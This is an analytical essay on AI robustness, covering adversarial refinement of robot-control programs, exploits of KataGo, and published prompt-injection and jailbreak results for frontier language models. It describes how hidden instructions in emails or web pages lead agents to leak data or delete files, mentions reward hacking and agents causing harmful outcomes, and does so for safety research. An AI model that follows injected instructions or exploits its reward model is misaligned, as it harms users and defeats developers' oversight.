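*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, November 2026) compares dedicated work on robustness with switching to a stronger model. In the study, language models wrote programs that control a robot arm. A finished program runs without further help from the model, so it must handle new camera angles, moved objects and other changes on its own.

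In their method, a second language model acts as an adversary. It reads the program and the records of earlier runs, looks for a likely weakness, and changes the simulated scene to make the program fail. The first model then revises the program, and the system keeps the revision only if it does better on the new scene and no worse on any earlier one. After eight cycles, the researchers froze the programs and tested them on altered scenes that neither model had seen during refinement.

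| System that writes the programs | Success without the adversary | Success with the adversary | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASPIRE | 60.7% | 80.6% | 19.9 |
| RALLY-Bob (the researchers' own) | 65.5% | 83.2% | 17.7 |
| RHO | 47.6% | 62.6% | 15.0 |
| GaP | 47.0% | 60.7% | 13.7 |

All four systems used Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5. Yoo and colleagues ran ASPIRE on 30 of the 40 tasks to compare it with a stronger model. Sonnet 5.5 alone succeeded 62.3% of the time. Switching to Anthropic's more capable Fable 5.2 raised this only to 71.1%, even with added advice on robustness. Adding the adversary to Sonnet 5.5 raised it to 82.6%, at about a third of the cost of Fable 5.2.

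Practising on scenes chosen by an adversary helped more than practising on randomly altered ones. In a smaller test on 12 tasks, practising on randomly altered scenes lowered success by 0.3 points. Scenes chosen by an adversary that saw only the records of earlier runs raised success by 2.5 points, and scenes chosen by one that could also read the program raised it by 14.8 points.

The improvement also carried over to a real robot. The original program placed a can in a box in 8 of 20 trials and failed every time when the researchers hid the can from one camera or moved the box during the task. The program refined with the adversary succeeded in all 20 trials without these disturbances, in 14 of 20 with the can hidden from one camera, and in all 20 with the box moved.

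These results are good evidence that a targeted search for weaknesses can improve robustness more than a better base model does. But they come from one stronger model and one system, and Yoo and colleagues did not report results for Fable 5.2 combined with the adversary, which might have done even better. They also tested the finished programs on a fixed set of altered scenes. A new adversary aimed at the finished program could find changes that break it much more often, as new attackers did with the repaired versions of KataGo.

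### Attack budgets and the strength of the victims

Experimenters choose how strong to make their attacks, and that choice can change the result. When Howe and colleagues compared models without special training, they gave their main attack ten search steps on three tasks and two on the other three, because using the same number for all six would have pushed some success rates close to 0 or 100%. A model that withstands ten steps may fail after 128. Measuring success over a range of step counts reduces this problem, but the results still apply only to the attack tested, and a better attack could make large models as easy to exploit as small ones.

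A smooth curve may also fail to predict results at higher budgets. KataGo's original attacker improved suddenly after a long period of little progress, so anyone extrapolating from its early results would have greatly overestimated KataGo's robustness.

Few of the attacked models are superhuman. The best image classifiers are still much less accurate under attack than humans are estimated to be. In Howe and colleagues' study, even the largest models got only about 61% to 71% of the helpfulness and harmlessness questions right, where guessing would get about 50%. On spam, the smallest Pythia model was already 98% accurate, so larger models could improve little on its accuracy without an attack. Neither case tests whether robustness improves as an agent goes from human level to far beyond it.

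The closest evidence comes from Go, where Tseng and colleagues' transformer and convolutional network both became more vulnerable to the original cyclic attack as they grew stronger. A more direct test would be to train Go programs of several sizes, all superhuman, and then train a new attacker against each one, using the same fraction of that program's training compute each time. If scale brings robustness, the attackers should win less often against the larger programs. No such experiment seems to have been published.

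## Robustness of frontier language models across releases

Frontier language models are the most capable general AI systems, and their developers release new ones every few months. Comparing releases can show whether the systems people use are getting harder to exploit. Unlike the controlled experiments, it can't isolate the effect of scale, because each release changes the model's size, training and safeguards together.

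### Error, inconsistency and attack

Language models fail in three ways that are easy to confuse. An ordinary error is a wrong answer to a normal question. An inconsistency is a pair of conflicting answers to inputs that mean the same thing. In an adversarial failure, someone chooses the input to make the model fail. Only the last corresponds to exploitation in games, because someone is searching for the worst case.

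Chess illustrates the first two. Hu and colleagues asked six language models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to evaluate 500 positions without pawns. They then rotated each board by 180 degrees, which should leave the evaluation almost unchanged, and asked again. They counted a pair of answers as consistent if the two evaluations differed by no more than the value of three pawns. Even with this generous limit, the most consistent model passed on only 10.6% of the pairs, and the least consistent on 1.6%.

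The models often misread the rotated board. They refused to evaluate a rotated position 1,367 times. Of those answers, 1,324 described the position as illegal or impossible, and 818 wrongly stated that one side had more than one king. The same positions produced only 355 refusals before rotation.

None of these models is superhuman at chess. Before any rotation, their evaluations differed from Stockfish's by an average of 3.3 to 7.4 pawns, depending on the model. The inconsistency the study found is therefore not evidence of a hidden weakness in strong players. Five of the six models answered without reasoning first. The study generated the positions by playing random moves and then removing the pawns, so they looked unlike those in a normal game. Nobody had searched for positions that would defeat a particular model.

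### Results against known attacks

Prompt injection is the adversarial failure with the best published figures. An attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for a user. If the model follows the instruction, it may send the user's private data to the attacker or delete files. As in the attacks on KataGo, a capable system fails because an opponent controls part of what it sees, although KataGo's attacker outplays it at its own task and a prompt injector does not. The tests below cover only models, so they can't show whether a human assistant, who might also fall for a fraudulent email, would do better.

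In December 2025 OpenAI warned that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025), the company had just found a new class of attacks on its browser agent through its own testing. It responded with stronger safeguards and a model trained on attacks.

The best comparison between developers comes from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents. It built a benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. The benchmark contains about 1,800 attacks from the competitions, chosen because they worked against several models. They cover coding, software tool use, and computer use, in which the model operates a graphical interface. The attacks don't adapt to the model being tested.

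Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both include results from this benchmark. System cards are the safety reports that developers publish with new models, and these two were published two days apart in September. OpenAI supplied the GPT figures in the table, and Anthropic supplied the others.

| Model | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds |
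| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 1.0% |

The attackers' success rate fell by about two-thirds from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and by more than four-fifths from Anthropic's Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Comparisons between the two companies are less exact because the sets of attacks differed slightly, and because OpenAI tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic turned off its prompt injection filters. Anthropic left on its filters for dangerous requests about hacking or biology, which pass such requests to an older Claude model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9, so the table doesn't describe the company's newest model.

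Figures from different versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable. The Decoder reports that at Opus 5's release in July, its attack success rate was 2.0% and Fable 5's was 2.8%. In September, the rates for the same two models were 4.8% and 6.5%. By then the benchmark had gained 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios, and the filters that switch to an older model were on for the first time. Comparing July's figure for Opus 5 with September's for Fable 5.1 gives a fall from 2.0% to 1.0%, but on the September version alone, the fall is from 4.8% to 1.0%.

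Anthropic also leaves out models that contestants attacked directly in the competitions, because those models usually do worse against attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means the attackers had not practised on any of the models in Anthropic's results.

### How a low success rate adds up

In the benchmark, Fable 5.1 and the older models that stood in for it failed in 5 of 7,124 runs, or about 0.07%. Suppose that every attempt has this same chance p of success and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

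1 − (1 − p)^n

For 15 attempts this gives 1.0%, which matches the published figure. For 1,000 attempts it gives about 50%.

The assumption of independence matters more as the number of attempts grows. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. Every copy contains the same text, and the same model may read them all, so the results are far from independent. The attack may work in many inboxes or fail in all of them. The chance of at least one success could then be much lower than 50%, but a success would harm many people at once.

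The formula badly underestimated how often an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, would withstand repeated attacks. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card of February 2026 reported that a single attack on the model during computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of 200 failures in a row would have been about one in 10^17, but the reported rate implies 21.4%. Some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts kept failing on the hard ones. The formula can instead underestimate the risk if an attacker learns from each failure and so has a better chance on the next attempt.

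### Attackers that learn

Anthropic also publishes results for Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new ones, with 200 attempts per scenario.

Newer models do much better in computer use. Opus 4.6's rates of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them are what 11 and 8 failures in 14 scenarios would give. Anthropic's September test also used 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each, and Shade succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in only two. If the scenarios were the same, this is a large improvement in seven months, although the attacker may have changed too.

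The coding results look very different. VentureBeat reports that in February, none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment succeeded. By September, Gray Swan had two versions of Shade for coding, and the stronger one had trained longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded across 40 scenarios when the models reasoned before answering. "Probes" are filters that inspect outside content before the model acts on it.

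| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios with a success, stronger attacker and probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

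Opus 5 seemed considerably more robust than either Fable model against the older attacker, but less robust than both against the stronger one. Weak attacks also made poker and Go programs look safer than they were.

The probes cut successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. They therefore help much less against an attacker who can try 200 times than against one who can try only once.

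Most of Fable 5.1's apparent weakness in this test comes from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A filter for hacking requests sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. This implies that attacks succeeded on nearly nine in ten of the requests Opus 4.8 handled. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

That is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the filter decided which requests it answered, and those may have been easier to handle safely. Shade had also trained against earlier Claude models, so it may have been better prepared to attack Opus 4.8 than Fable 5.1. In any case, users of the product deal with the combined system. A defence against one kind of misuse had exposed that system to another kind of attack, much as the ban on passing gave KataGo a new weakness.

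The fixed benchmark gave no warning of this problem. There, the fallback models failed only once in 1,653 runs.

Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive. Real attackers usually don't know the exact setting in which a model works, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. These are good reasons not to treat 56.9% as the risk in everyday use. They matter less to whether a persistent search can find weaknesses, since the test found them in almost every scenario.

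The search was also less thorough than the ones in Go. To match those experiments, Gray Swan would have to train a new attacker against Fable 5.1 with all its filters on, and report how much computation the attack took as a share of the computation used to train the model. That share is unknown for language models.

Browser agents did best with all safeguards on, but again nobody had tailored the attacks to them. Anthropic developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios against Fable 5 and in 10 against Fable 5.1. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, those numbers fell to one and zero.

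### How much effort experts need

Human experts can adapt freely, so their failures mean more than low scores on fixed attacks. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic hired outside testers to try to obtain help with hacking that the model should refuse:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. Its testers found no universal bypass, meaning one that works across many harmful tasks, and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they eventually obtained an exploit with the help of a second, less capable model.
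- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts, some of them automated, and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.

Seventy-four hours is a short time to search for weaknesses in a product that very large numbers of people can use, so a general bypass that takes months to find may still exist.

A successful attack is also harder to define for a language model than in Go, where the rules determine the winner. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that one was permitted work and that the other ten consisted of individual requests its policy allows. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also rejected a researcher's claim to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, saying that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic may be right in both cases, but it was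 judging whether its own product had failed.

Fable 5.1 did much better than Fable 5 against Gray Swan's fixed attacks, but the two were about equally robust in Anthropic's own adaptive test. In that test, an automated attacker can call the model up to 400 times per task and is told when the safeguards block a request.

### Filters, training and general capability

The effect of filters is the easiest to measure, because developers can test the same model with and without them. The effect of dedicated training is harder to measure. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on attacks from an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and credits this kind of training for much of the model's robustness. In the company's own tests of prompt injection through outside content, the failure rate fell from 3.77% of queries for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold reduction. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success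 rate fell only about threefold. The two tests measure different things, and OpenAI's also uses GPT-Red, so it probably favours a model trained against that attacker.

OpenAI took more care to include unfamiliar attacks when it tested whether users can talk Astra into giving harmful help. Half the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker that was not used in training. In a separate test, attackers unlike those used in training held longer conversations with the model and adapted to its answers. Astra did better than earlier models in both, which suggests that the training also helped against unfamiliar attacks. KataGo's repaired networks often remained vulnerable to such attacks.

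Some of the gain may still come from a more careful or capable model rather than from training on attacks. Astra also makes fewer harmful mistakes when nobody is attacking it. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, 18.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs had an unintended harmful outcome, compared with 3.4% of Astra's. OpenAI had also trained Astra to be careful in such situations, so this difference doesn't reflect capability alone. To separate the causes, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the attacks.

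Anthropic's results suggest that general capability alone isn't enough to make a model robust. Sonnet 5 is generally less capable than Opus 5, yet the stronger coding attacker succeeded on 19.5% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 90.9% against Opus 5. In computer use, Sonnet 5 was the more vulnerable model, with an attack success rate of 2.25% compared with 0.18% for Opus 5. Reasoning before answering reduced the stronger coding attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5 from 40.3% to 19.5%, but raised it against Opus 5 from 84.9% to 90.9%.

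## What researchers conclude, and the disputes between them

Researchers largely accept the Go experiments but disagree about what the results imply for other systems. Their opinions are weaker evidence than the experiments and less independent than they may look. Adam Gleave, Tony Wang, Tom Tseng and Kellin Pelrine all worked on both the original attack and the later study of defences, so the matching conclusions of those two papers count for little more than one opinion.

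### Whether capability brings robustness

Wang and colleagues conclude that "capabilities are not enough" and that making systems robust will take dedicated work. Tseng and colleagues came to a similar view after their three defences failed.

Gleave's essay for his organisation FAR.AI, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), gives the argument in full. It begins with image classifiers, which were still vulnerable to small, malicious changes almost ten years after researchers first described the problem. Gleave knew of no machine learning system doing a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Ordinary software has flaws too, but most attackers cannot take over a modern operating system remotely, whereas exploiting a learned system is "often alarmingly easy". The attack on KataGo counts against the hope that these failures come from a lack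 of skill and would disappear at human level or above.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, also thinks the problem is general. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he shows a picture of a cat, altered in ways people can hardly see, that a model labels as guacamole with 99% confidence. He says nobody needs protection from this particular mistake, but it points to "something fundamental for all machine learning models".

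The one exception to the track record is Cepheus, a poker program that nearly solved limit hold'em by storing a strategy for the whole game. Gleave accepts that programs can become almost unexploitable in narrow enough settings, so his claim is mainly about problems too large to solve this way.

### From Go to open-ended tasks

Go should be a favourable setting for robustness, so Wang and colleagues take their successful attack as a sign that many other systems are vulnerable. Someone attacking a language model can write almost anything, while an opponent in Go can only play legal moves.

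Gleave told *Scientific American* in 2024 that if researchers can't solve the problem in Go, there is "little prospect" of soon fixing jailbreaks, the prompts that get chatbots to give harmful answers. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, called the failed defences some of the strongest evidence yet that it is hard to make advanced models behave robustly. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois was more cautious about what the results mean for AI that far surpasses people. He thought the main lesson was how poorly researchers understand the systems they build.

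Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, in which case findings about Go might not apply to other tasks. An opponent in Go can spend more than 100 moves preparing one trap, and a single captured group can decide the game. Few other tasks give an attacker so much time to prepare and make one mistake so damaging.

Gleave's essay leaves open the possibility that a system with both human-level skill and broad knowledge would be naturally robust, even though neither has been enough alone. KataGo has learned only Go, so it has no other knowledge to fall back on when it misjudges a ring of stones.

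AI systems outside games may not need to withstand every attack. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Exploitable by Default*, Gleave compares them to banks. Tellers hand over the cash when threatened, yet robbery rarely pays because branches hold little money and the police respond. Developers can similarly limit an AI system's permissions, have other models check its work and ban users who attack it, whereas KataGo has no such outside protection during a game.

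Other differences make open-ended tasks harder. Image classifiers usually lose some ordinary accuracy when they are made robust, which Gleave calls a "robustness tax". Go programs can in principle avoid this loss. A developer in a hurry may prefer to keep the accuracy rather than make the system robust.

Results since 2024 partly support both sides. Known attacks on language models now succeed much less often, which is more progress than Gleave's remark about jailbreaks suggests, but stronger attackers still succeed.

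### When training itself finds the weakness

Gleave worries less about hostile users than about how developers train AI systems. They often train one model using scores from another, called a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Training pushes the first model towards whatever answers score highest. If the reward model gives high scores to some bad answers, training can find this flaw much as the Go attacker found KataGo's.

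Gleave's essay reports that reward models give high scores to some meaningless text. Developers reduce the problem by penalising the model being trained for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, but this also limits how much training can improve it.

Developers can keep correcting the reward model during training, an advantage KataGo lacked. If the model being trained starts producing strange answers that score well, people can give those answers low ratings and retrain the reward model. Gleave agrees that this can work, as long as the raters notice the problem in time and the answers don't fool them too. The approach is least reliable for work that people can't judge well, which is also the work where developers most want help from another model.

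They can also choose a different training method. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score is less likely than reinforcement learning to find a reward model's blind spots. A reward model might therefore be robust enough for some kinds of training even if a determined attacker could still exploit it.

### A specific flaw that training can remove

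If David Wu is right that the ring attack works because KataGo has seen too few rings to judge them well, the problem may be narrower, and more examples should help. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reported that two months of training on such positions had dramatically changed KataGo's judgement of many of them, and that it was still improving. Another participant welcomed the attack as a way to find and remove a weakness, and expected the method to work for other systems.

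The post describes two possibilities. KataGo might evaluate the safety of groups correctly apart from one or two bugs that training could fix. Or it might have a "huge field of miscalibrations", so that every repair leaves another exploit to find. The results of later experiments fall somewhere between the two, since repairs made new attacks harder but did not stop them.

One commenter thought that only KataGo had the flaw, because the attacker won few games against other programs. A member of Wang's team replied that the attacker's lowest win rate was 3.5%, and that a player who won that often against the world's top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3,245, high enough for the top 250. The commenter withdrew the claim.

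Nate Morse, a Go teacher, believes KataGo still has many weaknesses but doesn't think they matter much. Interviewed by Frank Lantz in *Go Lives* after Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026, he says the obvious ring attacks no longer work and any new exploit would have "a short lifespan" because the developers would train KataGo on it. He thinks looking for such mistakes is about as pointless as looking for a human player's mistakes.

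Morse's claim about the obvious attacks is plausible, but he cites no new tests. He also points out that the ring attack became famous because it is easy to understand. Other weaknesses may be too complicated for a person to notice or use, though a trained attacker could exploit them.

An exploit is short-lived only once someone has found it and told the developers. No one exploited the ring weakness for about three years after KataGo's release, and repairing it then took months. The delay does little harm to people who play Go for pleasure, but a similar weakness in a share-trading program could lose its owner a great deal of money before anyone fixed it.

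### A frozen program and unlimited rematches

Another objection is that the contest was unfair, because KataGo couldn't learn while the attacker practised against it. A human champion who forgot every game as soon as it ended, and had to keep playing the same opponent, might also lose to some strange strategy.

Gleave's essay suggests that people may have weaknesses like KataGo's that are harder to find, because experiments on people are expensive and nobody can copy a brain and test it millions of times. Some cult members have given up their possessions, freedom and even lives under other people's influence, so human intelligence doesn't protect everyone from manipulation.

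*There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a human champion's weaknesses are likely to differ in kind from KataGo's. A computer that studied Magnus Carlsen's chess would surely find flaws, but probably only another top grandmaster could exploit them, whereas a strong amateur can carry out the KataGo attack. The paper grants that the objection would hold if the computer had instead found two opening moves that gave Carlsen a stroke, because playing them would take no understanding of chess.

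Amateurs can stop the ring attack without having lost to it first, so a lack of memory can't be the whole explanation for KataGo's mistake.

The attacker had trained only to beat KataGo. Amateurs' wins against it show that they lack KataGo's weakness, but they may still have a comparable weakness of their own. To test that, researchers would have to train an attacker against one person over a huge number of games, and the attacker would have to win without simply becoming the better player.

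People have a clear advantage after a loss. A commenter on *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* points out that human experts remember a trick that beat them, or hear about it from others, while an AI system keeps losing to it. This partly supports the objection, because a program that continued to learn might stop losing too. However, attackers could then influence its training data to teach it new mistakes.

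### Whether to call such a program superhuman

Some of the disagreement is about words. The LessWrong post originally described Go as "unsolved", and commenters objected that "solved" has a stricter meaning in game theory. The author agreed to change the title, but the new one, which casts doubt on whether any Go program is superhuman, is also open to dispute.

Gleave told *Scientific American* that his team had started to say "typically superhuman", which is close to Wu's phrase "superhuman on average". Morse calls KataGo "100% superhuman". He is confident that even a perfect player would gain an advantage of at most one full stone, or about 14 points, against it.

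Morse's estimate assumes that the perfect player doesn't know which mistakes KataGo makes. The cyclic attacker, which had learned to exploit one of them, won a game by 83.5 points despite otherwise playing badly. Both figures can be right, because Morse's estimate applies to KataGo's ordinary play, not to games against an opponent that targets a weakness.

Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, human robustness, which a program fails if a person taking over some of its moves would reliably do better. The result depends on whether that person is a layperson, a professional or a world champion, and on which opponents researchers allow. For example, no program could pass against a far stronger opponent that beat it every time but resigned whenever a human took over a move. Anyone who calls a program superhuman in the worst case should therefore specify which people and which opponents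 they mean.

Everyone in this dispute accepts the results. A player who wants advice on a normal game can reasonably call KataGo superhuman, but the word is misleading if it leads someone to rely on a similar system when an opponent has a reason to look for its weaknesses.

### Forecasts

Gleave's essay estimates when researchers will solve the problem relative to the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

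| When researchers solve robustness | Probability | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before transformative AI | 20% | A breakthrough, or steady progress alongside capability |
| After transformative AI | 45% | Much more money for research, and AI systems that help with it |
| Never | 35% | Better methods help attackers as well as defenders |

In the essay, the problem counts as solved once nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This is a much lower standard than making a Go program unbeatable. It would be met even if attackers were always able to trick AI systems into giving them 10% more in a trade.

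Gleave supports the middle forecast with the history of cryptography, where codebreakers kept up with codemakers for a long time. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, but experts still believe its successor, adopted in 2001, is secure in practice. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a cipher's designers can state exactly what an attacker must not be able to do, while nobody can list every harmful action an AI system should avoid.

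In the interview for The Cognitive Revolution, recorded around the start of 2024, Gleave estimated very roughly that capability was growing ten times as fast as robustness when developers only made models larger. He guessed that the attacks known at the time would keep working until about GPT-7 if developers added no defences. The safer results of 2026 don't refute this, because those models had both filters and special training. He and his colleagues later found that larger models without special training weren't reliably more robust, a result less favourable to scale than his early impression.

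An opinion piece from the University of Edinburgh quotes a report which found that a better understanding of models' internals had helped both attackers and defenders, "without a clear winner". If that balance lasts, Gleave's third outcome becomes more likely. In his essay, he suggests checking by measuring whether robustness improves more slowly than capability, at the same rate, or faster. The gap would close without a new method only if robustness improved faster.
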